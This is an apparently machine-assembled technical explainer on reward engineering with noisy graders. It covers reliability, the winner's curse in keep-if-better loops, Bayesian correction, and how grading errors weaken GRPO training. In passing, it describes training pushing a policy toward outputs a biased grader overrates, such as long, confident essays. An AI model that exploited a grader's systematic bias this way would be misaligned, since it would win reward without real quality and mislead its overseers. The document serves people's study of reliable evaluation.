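# Reward engineering with noisy evaluators: how inconsistent grading limits what can be optimised

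## Random error, repeatable error and what it means to optimise a score

Reward engineering is the design of the scores that a machine-learning system learns from. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader gives it a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The grader may be a person, a language model or a program. All of these make mistakes, and many give a different score when they grade the same work again.

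Suppose a language model grades the same student essay five times on a 100-point scale, using the same rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns 70, 72, 69, 73 and 71. *iRULER* (2026), a paper on a tool for revising drafts, reports about this much scatter for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model graded 640 essays by learners of English five times each, and the standard deviation of an essay's five scores averaged 1.7 points. The scores varied even though the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output, was set to zero.

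A training run that grades each draft once gets only one of the five numbers. If other drafts score around 71, a score of 69 makes the model less likely to produce this draft in future and a score of 73 makes it more likely, though the draft is the same in both cases.

Some graders vary more from run to run. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had models grade 23 students' notebooks five times each, and GPT-5 gave the same total in all five runs for only 13% of students. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of cases on one chat benchmark.

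### The parts of a score

A grader, in the broad sense, is anything that turns a piece of work into a score. It can be a language model, called a model judge, or a program such as a set of unit tests, called a checker. This definition includes tools that researchers often treat separately. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models, which supply training signals, and evaluation metrics, which monitor how well a model performs, both take in content and return a score for how good it is.

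Any such score has three parts:

$$s = q + b + e$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the work by the designer's chosen standard, $b$ is the repeatable error and $e$ is the random error. If the grader scored the same output over and over under unchanged conditions, the average score would approach $q + b$. Repeatable error, also called bias or systematic error, is the difference between that long-run average and the true quality. Random error, or noise, is the difference between any one score and the long-run average, so its own average is zero by definition.

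The invented numbers below show five gradings of each of two essays. Essay B is worse, but it is long and confident, and this grader tends to favour such essays.

| | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality (hidden) | 70 | 62 |
| Repeatable error (hidden) | 0 | +10 |
| Random errors (hidden) | +2, −3, +1, −1, +1 | +2, −2, −1, +1, 0 |
| Five scores (visible) | 72, 67, 71, 69, 71 | 74, 70, 71, 73, 72 |
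| Mean of the five (visible) | 70 | 72 |

The scatter in the last two rows alone suggests that each reading is accurate to within a few points, but those rows don't reveal the ten points that Essay B did not earn. Re-grading and averaging makes the comparison slightly worse. If each single reading of A is paired with each single reading of B, A scores higher in 4 of the 25 pairs, whereas comparing the averages always favours B, the worse essay.

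Repeatable errors do harm when they differ from one output to the next, because a system can raise its score by moving towards the outputs that the grader overrates. A grader that takes 20 points off every output does no harm, since both of the optimisation methods described below work by comparing outputs, and the comparisons stay the same.

Which errors count as random also depends on how grading is repeated. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve model judges score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each. Variation between repeated gradings by the same judge accounted for 7.8% of the variance in scores. The choice of judge accounted for another 32%: 16.7% because some judges were harsher overall, 14.3% because particular judges scored particular essays unusually high or low, and 1% because judges differed by essay topic. If a pipeline always uses the same judge,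 re-grading can reveal only the 7.8%, and in Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". If it draws a new judge for every grading, the 32% also becomes random error that re-grading can reveal. Errors that all twelve judges share stay hidden either way, since they look like real differences between essays.

The usual summary of a grader's consistency is its reliability: the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between the things it scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the notation above,

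$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q+b)}{\mathrm{Var}(q+b)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

"Real" here has a narrow meaning. The formula comes from classical test theory, the statistics behind school examinations, which treats an observed score as a "true score" plus error. It defines the true score as the average over repeated measurements, so the true score includes any repeatable error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. The chapter applies the same point to model judges that favour whichever answer comes first. This bias shifts the verdict consistently, so a reliability analysis cannot detect it.

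In the essay test, GPT-4.1's five runs agreed with one another at 0.95 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, but their average agreed with expert scores at only 0.68 on a related coefficient. Averaging had already removed most of the model's random error, so the shortfall must come from the model's repeatable errors or the experts' own mistakes. The two coefficients alone are not enough to determine how much comes from each.

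Reliability also depends on the set of things being graded, which matters a good deal for training. Suppose a grader's random error has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Across a class of essays whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/(100 + 2.9), or 0.97. If the same grader scores several drafts that one model wrote for one prompt, and their quality has a standard deviation of only 2 points, reliability drops to 4/(4 + 2.9), or 0.58, even though the grader's error is unchanged. A grader that is good enough to mark a class may therefore be poor at telling a model's own drafts apart.

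### Two ways to optimise a score

Training by reward works in many small steps. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. In one common method, the policy generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the group-relative advantage, sets the direction and size of the update, so outputs that score above the mean become slightly more probable and those below it slightly less.

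A draft that gets a 73 by luck is therefore reinforced more than its quality warrants. But each step brings new outputs and new random errors, so over thousands of steps the effects of these errors tend to cancel, while the effects of real differences in quality accumulate. Repeatable errors also accumulate. If the grader overrates long, confident essays, every step pushes the policy towards writing them.

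The other process is a keep-if-better loop. A program, now often a language model, proposes a change to a prompt, a piece of code or a training recipe. The grader scores the result, and the loop keeps the change if the score rose. Each decision is all or nothing, and later changes build on it. Suppose again that readings scatter by 1.7 points, and that the loop takes one reading before the change and one after. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a change that makes the work half a point worse will still look like an improvement about 42% of the time. The loop then keeps both the change and a score that was partly luck.

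This matters in practice for gains of the size such systems produce. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, studied a similar loop, in which one model writes a project, another grades it and the first revises, for three rounds. The second revision raised the average score by about 5 percentage points. When the same grader scored the same final submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and Alexander estimates that about half of the round-to-round difference is within the grader's noise. Averaging over many runs can still establish a 5-point gain, but a loop that must decide on one submission from a single grading relies on much weaker evidence.

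### Where the concern comes from

The term "reward engineering" goes back to Dewey's *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014), a paper for an AAAI symposium. Two years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it for a specific problem. An agent acts, an evaluator smarter than the agent examines a record of what it did, and the evaluation yields a reward between 0 and 1. The designer has to set up this process so that an agent that learns to get high rewards also behaves well.

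Christiano allowed any number of calls to the evaluator, which in effect sets random error aside because enough calls would average it away. The main difficulties in Christiano's account of direct evaluation are repeatable, so the early worry about reward engineering was mostly about $b$. For example, an agent that is supposed to draw an original picture might copy an existing one with a few alterations. The agent needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the evaluator could have to compare the result with every picture in existence to catch it. An evaluator who misses the copy the first time will probably miss it the tenth time too.

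Noise appears by name in the "verifier's law" that Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed. According to the law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through checking at once
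- noise is low
- the reward is continuous, so that solutions can be ranked by how good they are

A task such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons has all five properties. The checker computes a length, which is the same each time it checks the same arrangement. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems of this sort by keeping candidates that score better.

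In this list, "low noise" covers repeatable error as well as random error. Wei defines it as verification "as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible", and both kinds of error weaken that correlation. Suppose two graders score work whose quality has a variance of 100. One adds random error with a variance of 100, and the other adds repeatable error of the same size, unrelated to quality. Both graders' scores correlate with quality at 0.71, so they are equally noisy by this definition. Averaging 25 scores per piece of work raises the first grader's correlation to 0.98 but leaves the second's at 0.71. Anyone deciding whether to pay for repeated grading therefore needs to know which kind of error a grader makes, which can't be determined from the original correlation.

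The evidence for the law is also loose. Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of these are easy to verify, but adds that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Hard-to-verify tasks are therefore largely missing from the comparison. The properties also tend to occur together. A task with an answer key is usually quick to check, easy to check in bulk, uncontroversial and free of noise.

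Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and how it performs on open-ended ones. For open-ended tasks, they cite their own trials of whether AI agents can do research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Noisy grading could produce such a gap by holding back training. The gap could also arise if open-ended tasks were longer, if feedback on them took weeks, if their graders had strong repeatable errors, or if developers had built fewer training environments for them. They do not measure grader noise or attribute the gap to it. Isolating the effect of noise requires an experiment that holds the task, the model and the budget fixed and changes only the random error in the reward.

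### Two readings of one claim

Wei also writes that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". People who build training systems often assume something like the converse, that an objective can be optimised only if it can be measured consistently. Neither statement implies the other, and the second can mean two different things.

On the strong reading, optimisation fails unless the grader gives the same output the same score every time. One clear case of a model improving on rewards that vary between gradings would refute this. Repeatability would also not be enough for success, because without its random errors the grader in the table of essays would be perfectly consistent and would still score the worse essay higher every time.

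The weak reading has two conditions. First, in at least most of the pairs that the process compares, the better output must have the higher average score, $q + b$. Second, the budget must allow enough scores to detect the difference despite the noise. If scores scatter by 1.7 points, separating two versions that differ by 2 points takes about 6 scores of each for the difference to be twice its standard error. Separating versions that differ by half a point takes more than 90 of each. The number of scores needed grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the gain, so a process that has already made its large improvements needs far more grading per decision to find small ones.

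Paying for more readings can meet the second condition but not the first, because more readings from the same grader will not correct an order that the grader reliably gets wrong.

The weak reading is the more plausible of the two and also the harder to refute, because whenever training on a noisy reward fails, a defender can reply that there was too little grading or training. This reading is definite only if it includes figures for how much extra grading or training a given amount of random error requires.

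## The theory of picking the best of several noisily scored candidates

A keep-if-better loop often proposes several candidate changes at once, scores each one and keeps whichever scores highest. The winner is usually better than a typical candidate, but it has usually been lucky too, so its score tends to overstate how good it is. This tendency, called the winner's curse, arises even when each candidate's score is right on average.

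The effect is easiest to see when all the candidates have the same true value. If there are three candidates, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 too high on average. With thirty candidates, it will be about 2 too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes both figures in its account of Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which gave the effect its other common name. Smith and Winkler were writing about decision analysis, where an executive might pick the project with the highest estimated value. Even if the estimates are unbiased, an executive who takes them at face value should expect disappointment, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates.

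### How much of the winner's lead is real

Candidates normally do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose that the true effects of the candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and that the errors in their scores follow another with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. Now take all the candidates that score 4 points above average. Some of them really are 4 points better than average, and others are 1 point better and had 3 points of luck. If true effects vary little and errors vary a lot, the lucky ones are more common. For normal distributions, the average over all of them is

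$$\text{expected true lead} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}\times\text{measured lead}$$

where a candidate's lead is its distance above the average of its group. The fraction is the reliability of the scores. The formula applies to the winner as well as to any other candidate. The loop picks the winner from the measured scores alone, so the fact that a candidate won carries no information about its luck beyond what the scores already contain.

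Animal breeders have used the same relation, which they call the breeder's equation, since the 1930s. If a farmer breeds only from rams and ewes that weigh 10 kilograms more than the average for their sex, and 30% of the variation in weight is heritable, the offspring should weigh about 3 kilograms more than average.

The size of the winner's lead also depends on the number of candidates, $K$. Let $\kappa_K$ be the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. Then

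$$\text{measured lead}=\kappa_K\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2},\qquad \text{overstatement}=\kappa_K\,\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

Consider a loop that rewrites a prompt and scores each rewrite by the percentage of test items a model gets right. The true effects of the rewrites have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each item contributes a variance of 0.1 to the measured difference between a rewrite and the current prompt, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. That is roughly what happens when the two prompts lead to different results on 10% of items, and it falls within the range of 0.03 to 0.2 that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, report for rewritten instructions. With 100 items the error variance is 0.1/100, or 0.001, so the standard deviation is about 0.032, or 3.2 points. The best of four rewrites then looks like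 this:

| | 100 items | 1,600 items | Perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Winner's measured lead | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Winner's expected true lead | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

With 100 test items, about 70% of the winner's measured lead is luck. With 1,600 items, the measured lead is smaller and the true lead is larger, so a team that enlarges its test set may report smaller gains even as its real gains grow.

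Noise weakens selection here but doesn't stop it. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg used the same mathematics, which describes the largest of several random draws, to predict how much noise slows a genetic algorithm, a search method that creates new solutions by combining the winners of small tournaments. In the prompt example, using 100-item scores to pick the best of four prompts works about as well as using perfect scores to pick the better of two.

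These figures assume that each candidate's error is independent of the candidate's own true effect and of the other candidates' errors. They also assume normal distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that errors with heavier tails can make strong selection harmful. The true lead in the formula is a lead in the grader's long-run average score, which is a lead in quality only if any repeatable error the grader makes is the same for every candidate.

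### What a correction can repair

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional, one of four kinds of Goodhart's law. The law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. In the regressional kind, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. They regard this kind as the most fundamental and write that "it cannot be avoided". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, offers the remedy "just use Bayes!" and describes this kind as apparently the easiest to beat.

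Both can be right, because noise inflates the winner's measured lead and also makes it harder to pick the best candidate. A Bayesian correction addresses the first problem by multiplying the measured lead by the reliability, which lowers the expected gain from 3.9 points to 1.1. It can't recover the further point that perfect measurement would have gained.

The correction often doesn't change which candidate is picked, because shrinking every lead by the same fraction keeps the candidates in the same order. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is the value lost by not picking the truly best option. Someone who cares only about regret doesn't need an accurate estimate and can often take the top scorer.

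*Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports how much the winner's estimate overstates its true value, and how often the winner is the best option, for three options with equally spaced true values. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate is 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the decision maker picks the nominally best option only a third of the time, though picking another loses no value. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winner's estimate is still 0.54 standard deviations too high. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) An optimisation loop may therefore pick well and still report inflated gains.

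The correction does change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, each label being the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The box labelled 60 looks best, but all nine contain 45 coins, fewer than the box labelled 50.

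Someone who saw only the labels could have worked this out. The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5. Almost all of the spread must be noise, so the reliability is about 0.07. The best guess for the box labelled 60 is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49.4. That is slightly less than the 50 coins in the box with the exact label. The same sort of choice arises when a loop has tested some candidates on far more items than others.

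The correction requires a prior, an assumption about how much the true effects vary. With enough candidates, this can be estimated from the scores, as it was from the labels here. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on a system that improves prompts through repeated tests, estimates a standard deviation of 1.88% for the true effects of its changes, against an average standard error of 3.05% for the measurements. That implies a reliability of about 0.28, close to that of the 100-item example. The average effect was 1.02%, so a change that measured 5% would have an expected true effect of only about 2.1%. *SAGE* describes its own uncorrected total gain of 29.4% as "optimistically biased".

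### The cost of telling two candidates apart

Better measurement is expensive. Suppose that single readings of a candidate scatter with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the grader takes $n$ readings of each of two candidates whose true difference is $\Delta$. The measured difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For $\Delta$ to equal $z$ standard errors, the number of readings per candidate must be

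$$n\approx\frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\sigma$ = 5 points, $\Delta$ = 1 point and $z$ = 2, this comes to 200 readings of each candidate. Reducing $\Delta$ to half a point raises the number to 800.

With 200 readings each, a candidate that is truly one point better scores higher about 98% of the time. But if the loop also requires the measured difference to exceed two standard errors, that candidate passes only half the time. Raising the pass rate to 80% takes about 400 readings of each candidate.

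Comparing two candidates takes fewer items if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose two prompts each get 70% of items right. If they are tested on separate items, the difference between their scores has a variance of about 0.42 per item. If they are tested on the same items and their results differ on 10% of them, the variance is 0.1, because the difficulty of the items largely cancels. Even then, a true difference of 2 points takes 1,000 shared items to reach two standard errors.

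### Few candidates scored often, or many scored once

A loop with a fixed budget has to divide it between trying more candidates and measuring each one more precisely. Engineers who compare designs by running random simulations face the same problem, and *Simulation optimization* (2017), a review of their field, describes two versions of it. In ranking and selection, the user sets a required probability of picking the best design and an "indifference zone", the smallest difference worth detecting, and the goal is to use as few runs as possible. The indifference zone takes the place of $\Delta$ in the formula above, and without it a near-tie could use up the whole budget. In the other version, the number of runs is fixed and the goal is to allocate them in the best way.

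The prompt example shows what is at stake in a single round. Suppose the loop can afford 400 item scores in total:

| Candidates × items each | Winner's measured lead | Winner's expected true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 200 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| 4 × 100 | 3.9 | 1.10 |
| 8 × 50 | 7.0 | 1.16 |
| 16 × 25 | 11.7 | 1.07 |

Going from four to sixteen candidates hardly changes the true lead but triples the measured lead. Spreading the budget thinly therefore does little harm to the choice of candidate but greatly inflates the reported lead. With 6,400 scores, however, trying more candidates is clearly worthwhile. Sixteen candidates scored on 400 items each give a true lead of 2.8 points, compared with 1.9 for four candidates scored on 1,600 items each. These calculations leave out the resources needed to produce the candidates.

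Results are less consistent for searches that run over many rounds. *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005) surveys studies that compare re-scoring solutions with keeping a larger population. A large population contains many similar solutions, so bad luck for one is likely to be offset by good luck for another. One study of a genetic algorithm found that the larger population worked better. Another study, of a different search method on a simple test function, found that re-scoring worked better than producing more offspring, but that more offspring worked better when the method averaged several parents to make each new solution.

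Greater noise seems to call for a larger population in at least some models. In simulations for *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026), the heaviest noise slowed small populations' progress by several orders of magnitude. This slowdown shrank quickly as the population grew, and the best population size rose with the variance of the noise.

Re-scoring each solution too many times can also slow the search. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) analyses a loop with one current solution and one new candidate at a time, on a problem where the score is the number of consecutive ones at the start of a bit string. As the number of times each solution is scored rises, the expected running time falls from exponential to polynomial in the length of the string, then becomes exponential again.

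The long-run average can put solutions in the wrong order, as it did with the two essays. Suppose a grader flips one randomly chosen bit of a ten-bit string, then counts the ones before the first zero. A string of ten ones scores 4.5 on average. A string of nine ones and a final zero scores 4.6, because one flip in ten corrects the last bit and gives it the full ten. The perfect string will often have the higher average over a few readings by chance, but the flawed one will nearly always come out ahead over thousands.

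Qian and colleagues also prove that on some problems no fixed number of readings works but using a population does, and that on others a loop needs to vary the number of readings as it runs. Jin and Branke describe practical schemes that vary the number, taking more readings only until they can tell the contenders apart. This avoids wasting readings on candidates that are clearly worse.

### When the winner must also beat the current version

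The leads so far are over the average candidate. Whether the winner should be adopted depends on how it compares with the incumbent, the version already in use, which may well be better than the average candidate. In the 100-item example, the winner's expected true lead is 1.1 points. If the average rewrite is half a point worse than the incumbent, always adopting the winner gains 0.6 points per round on average, but if the average rewrite is 3 points worse, it loses 1.9.

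Hu and Tang model this decision. For each candidate,

$$\text{measured gain}=\text{true gain}+\text{shared error}+\text{own error}$$

The candidates share an error because the loop compares them all with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those items, all the candidates look good. This error cancels when the loop ranks the candidates against one another, but it remains when the loop compares the winner with the incumbent.

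Suppose that half of the error variance in the 100-item example is shared. The reliability of the ranking then rises from 0.29 to 0.44, and the winner's expected true lead over its group rises from 1.1 to 1.4 points. But the evidence that the whole group beats the incumbent becomes weaker, because a single shared error may make all four candidates look good. If proposals are truly 1 point worse than the incumbent on average, a winner that measures 4 points above the incumbent has an expected true gain of 1.2 points when its group's measured average is −1, but about zero when that average is +3.

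If there is no shared error, Hu and Tang's rule reduces to a simple threshold. Let $\mu$ be the average true effect of a proposal. The loop should accept the winner only if its measured gain exceeds

$$-\mu\,\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

When proposals neither help nor harm on average, the best threshold is zero, which is the ordinary rule of keeping any change that scores better. When the average proposal loses 1 point, the threshold in the example is 2.5 points with 100 items and 0.16 points with 1,600. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would require 5.2 points with 100 items regardless of the proposals' quality, so it would reject many changes worth making.

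The rule maximises the expected gain of one round without accounting for effects on later rounds. It also requires knowing $\mu$ and $\sigma_T$, and in Hu and Tang's own experiments rules of this kind did not improve complete runs. The accepted scores are still biased upwards. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper on online experiments at Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) note that the bias in a winner's estimate grows with both the selection threshold and the noise. This is because candidates that clear a higher threshold have usually benefited more from luck.

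In this model, a loop can also get steadily worse while its records show steady progress. Suppose every proposal lowers true performance by exactly 1 point, and the loop tries four proposals per round, drawing 100 fresh items each time. With independent errors of 3.2 points, at least one of the four will appear to beat the incumbent in 85% of rounds. The loop then accepts the highest-scoring proposal, and accepted changes show an average gain of about 2.8 points. After ten rounds, true performance has fallen by about 8.5 points, while the recorded gains add up to about 24.

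Trying more candidates makes this worse. With sixteen per round, the loop accepts a harmful change almost every time. With four candidates, using 1,600 items lowers the rate to 35%, which slows the decline but doesn't stop it. No way of ranking these candidates would help, because there are no good ones to find. The Bayesian rule rejects them all because its threshold grows without limit as the spread of true effects shrinks towards zero.

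This argument depends on fresh items in every round, but most loops reuse the same ones. An incumbent that won partly by luck on those items then keeps its lucky score. If luck added 3 points to that score and a new candidate doesn't share it, the candidate must be more than 3 points better to look like an improvement. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It could protect a loop from harmful changes, but it could also block real improvements, and their model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

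### Luck and bias in a single round

The formula for the winner's lead is the same whether or not the error would recur on a second grading, so a repeatable error that varies between candidates and is unrelated to their quality inflates the winner's score as much as random error of the same size. *Embedded Agency* illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. A tape measure gives almost the same height every time, but the tallest players will still be less skilled than their height suggests.

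The two errors part company when the grader scores the candidates again. Take the best of four in the 100-item example, with the total error held fixed and divided in different ways:

| Make-up of the error | Winner's lead, first scoring | Winner's average lead, second scoring | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 3.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Half random, half repeatable | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| All repeatable | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

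If the error is all random, the second scoring gives an unbiased estimate, because the loop did not use it to choose the winner. If the error is all repeatable, the winner keeps its whole lead and looks more convincing than before. If the error is a mix of the two, a fall from 3.9 to 2.5 might persuade a careful team that it had removed the effect of luck, even though more than half of the remaining lead is still error.

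The errors in the second scoring must also be independent of those in the first. If a model gives the same outputs on the same 100 items and a checker marks them against the same key, the score will be the same, however unrepresentative the items are. New items would expose that error, but not a wrong rule in the checker or a model judge's bias towards long answers. Jin and Branke describe the same problem for engineers who replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation. The approximation's errors are repeatable, so the search must still use the original simulation for some scores.

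## The theory of training a model on a noisy reward

Unlike a keep-if-better loop, training by reward moves in small steps, and random errors tend to cancel across them. Robbins and Monro proved a similar result for a simpler problem in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951).

An experimenter can turn a dial to any setting $x$ and take a reading. Readings at the same setting vary, but their average rises with $x$, and the experimenter wants the setting where the average equals a target $\alpha$. After the $n$th reading, $y_n$, the experimenter moves the dial from $x_n$ to

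$$x_{n+1}=x_n+a_n(\alpha-y_n)$$

A reading above the target moves the dial down and a reading below it moves the dial up, by an amount that depends on the step size $a_n$.

The method works even when each reading is only a yes or a no. A biologist might use it to find the dose at which half of all animals respond to a drug, testing one animal at a time. Each test yields 1 or 0, never 0.5, yet the doses still converge on the correct one. Kiefer and Wolfowitz adapted the method to find a maximum, estimating the slope from noisy readings on both sides of the current setting. The strong version of the claim about consistent measurement, that optimisation needs a grader that repeats its scores exactly, is therefore false in theory.

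Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic approximation* gives the modern conditions on the step sizes:

$$\sum a_n=\infty,\qquad \sum a_n^2<\infty$$

The first condition lets the dial move any distance, so it can recover from a bad starting point. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough to keep the total variance from the errors finite. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both. If the average reading rises by one unit per unit of the dial, each new setting with these steps is the average of the estimates implied by the readings so far.

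Constant steps break the second condition. In the same example, a constant step of 0.1 leaves the dial jittering around the right setting with a standard deviation 0.23 times that of a single reading. A step of 0.01 reduces this to 0.07 times, but the dial then takes about 69 readings instead of 7 to halve its initial error.

The errors must also average zero. If every reading is 2 units too high, the dial still settles reliably, but 2 units too low, and taking more readings doesn't correct this.

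### One update with group-relative advantages

A common way to train language models by reward is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. If the $G$ outputs to a prompt earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the group-relative advantage of output $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm then computes, for each output, the change to the model's parameters that would make that output more likely. It multiplies each change by the output's advantage and averages the results over the group.

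Suppose a pass/fail grader accepts three outputs out of eight. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each accepted output gets an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected one gets −0.77. If the grader had wrongly rejected one of the three, all eight advantages would have changed, to +1.73 for each of the two outputs still accepted and −0.58 for each of the six rejected.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with pass/fail rewards the whole update reduces to

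$$\text{update}=\sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{accepted}}-\bar s_{\text{rejected}}),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of accepted outputs and each $\bar s$ is the average parameter change that would make outputs of that kind more likely. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It peaks at 0.5 when the group splits evenly and is zero when the grader gives every output the same verdict, since the algorithm then has nothing to compare.

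GRPO also limits how far training can move the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set proportion from one batch to the next. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages the policy from drifting from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

### How grading errors shrink the signal

Suppose a pass/fail grader accepts right outputs at a rate TPR (the true positive rate) and wrong outputs at a rate FPR (the false positive rate). A right output earns 1 with probability TPR and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is TPR. A wrong output's average reward is FPR. The gap between them is Youden's index:

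$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

With a perfect grader the gap is 1, so grading errors multiply it by $J$. Subtracting the group's mean shifts every reward in the group by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged.

A grader's errors on a given output do not average to zero. A right output should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, so errors can only lower the reward for right outputs and raise it for wrong ones. If the grader accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, its long-run average scores are 0.9 and 0.3, a systematic error of −0.1 on right outputs and +0.3 on wrong ones. Training can still succeed because a policy's average reward equals the false positive rate (FPR, here 0.3) plus $J$ (the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.6) times its share of right outputs. As long as $J$ is positive, the policy with the highest average reward also has the largest share of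 right outputs.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in a large group is $\sigma=\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, where $a$ is the share of outputs the grader accepts. The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong outputs is therefore $J/\sigma$.

If half the outputs are right, the same grader has a $J$ of 0.6 and accepts 60% of outputs, so $\sigma$ is 0.49 and the gap is 1.22. With a perfect grader, the gap would be 1/0.5, or 2.0. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the advantages a variance of 1 in both cases, so if every output affects the parameters about equally strongly, the noise in the update is the same and only the signal is weaker. Matching the perfect grader's signal-to-noise ratio takes (2.0/1.22)², or about 2.7, times as many samples.

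The cost depends on how often the policy is right and on which errors the grader makes, even when $J$ stays at 0.6:

| Share of outputs that are right | Accepts 90% of right, 30% of wrong | Accepts 60% of right, 0% of wrong | Accepts 100% of right, 40% of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1 times | 1.7 times | 7.7 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 4.1 times | 7.7 times | 1.7 times |

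False positives do the most damage when most outputs are wrong, because they outnumber the right answers among the accepted outputs, and false negatives do the most when most outputs are right. $J$ alone therefore doesn't determine how much extra sampling a team needs.

### Rate, not fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap into an equation for the course of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. In the simplest version, with one kind of right output and one kind of wrong output,

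$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ arises because the algorithm needs both right and wrong outputs to compare. The other arises because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves when the parameter behind it changes. Everything in the equation except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training:

- If $J$ is above 0, $p$ falls towards 0 and the policy learns.
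- If $J$ is 0, the equation predicts no movement, and the policy drifts with the luck of sampling.
- If $J$ is below 0, $p$ rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew.

A grader that accepts 50% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones has a $J$ of −0.1, so further training on its rewards makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the reward in coding experiments and found that training switched from improving the policy to harming it as $J$ fell below around zero.

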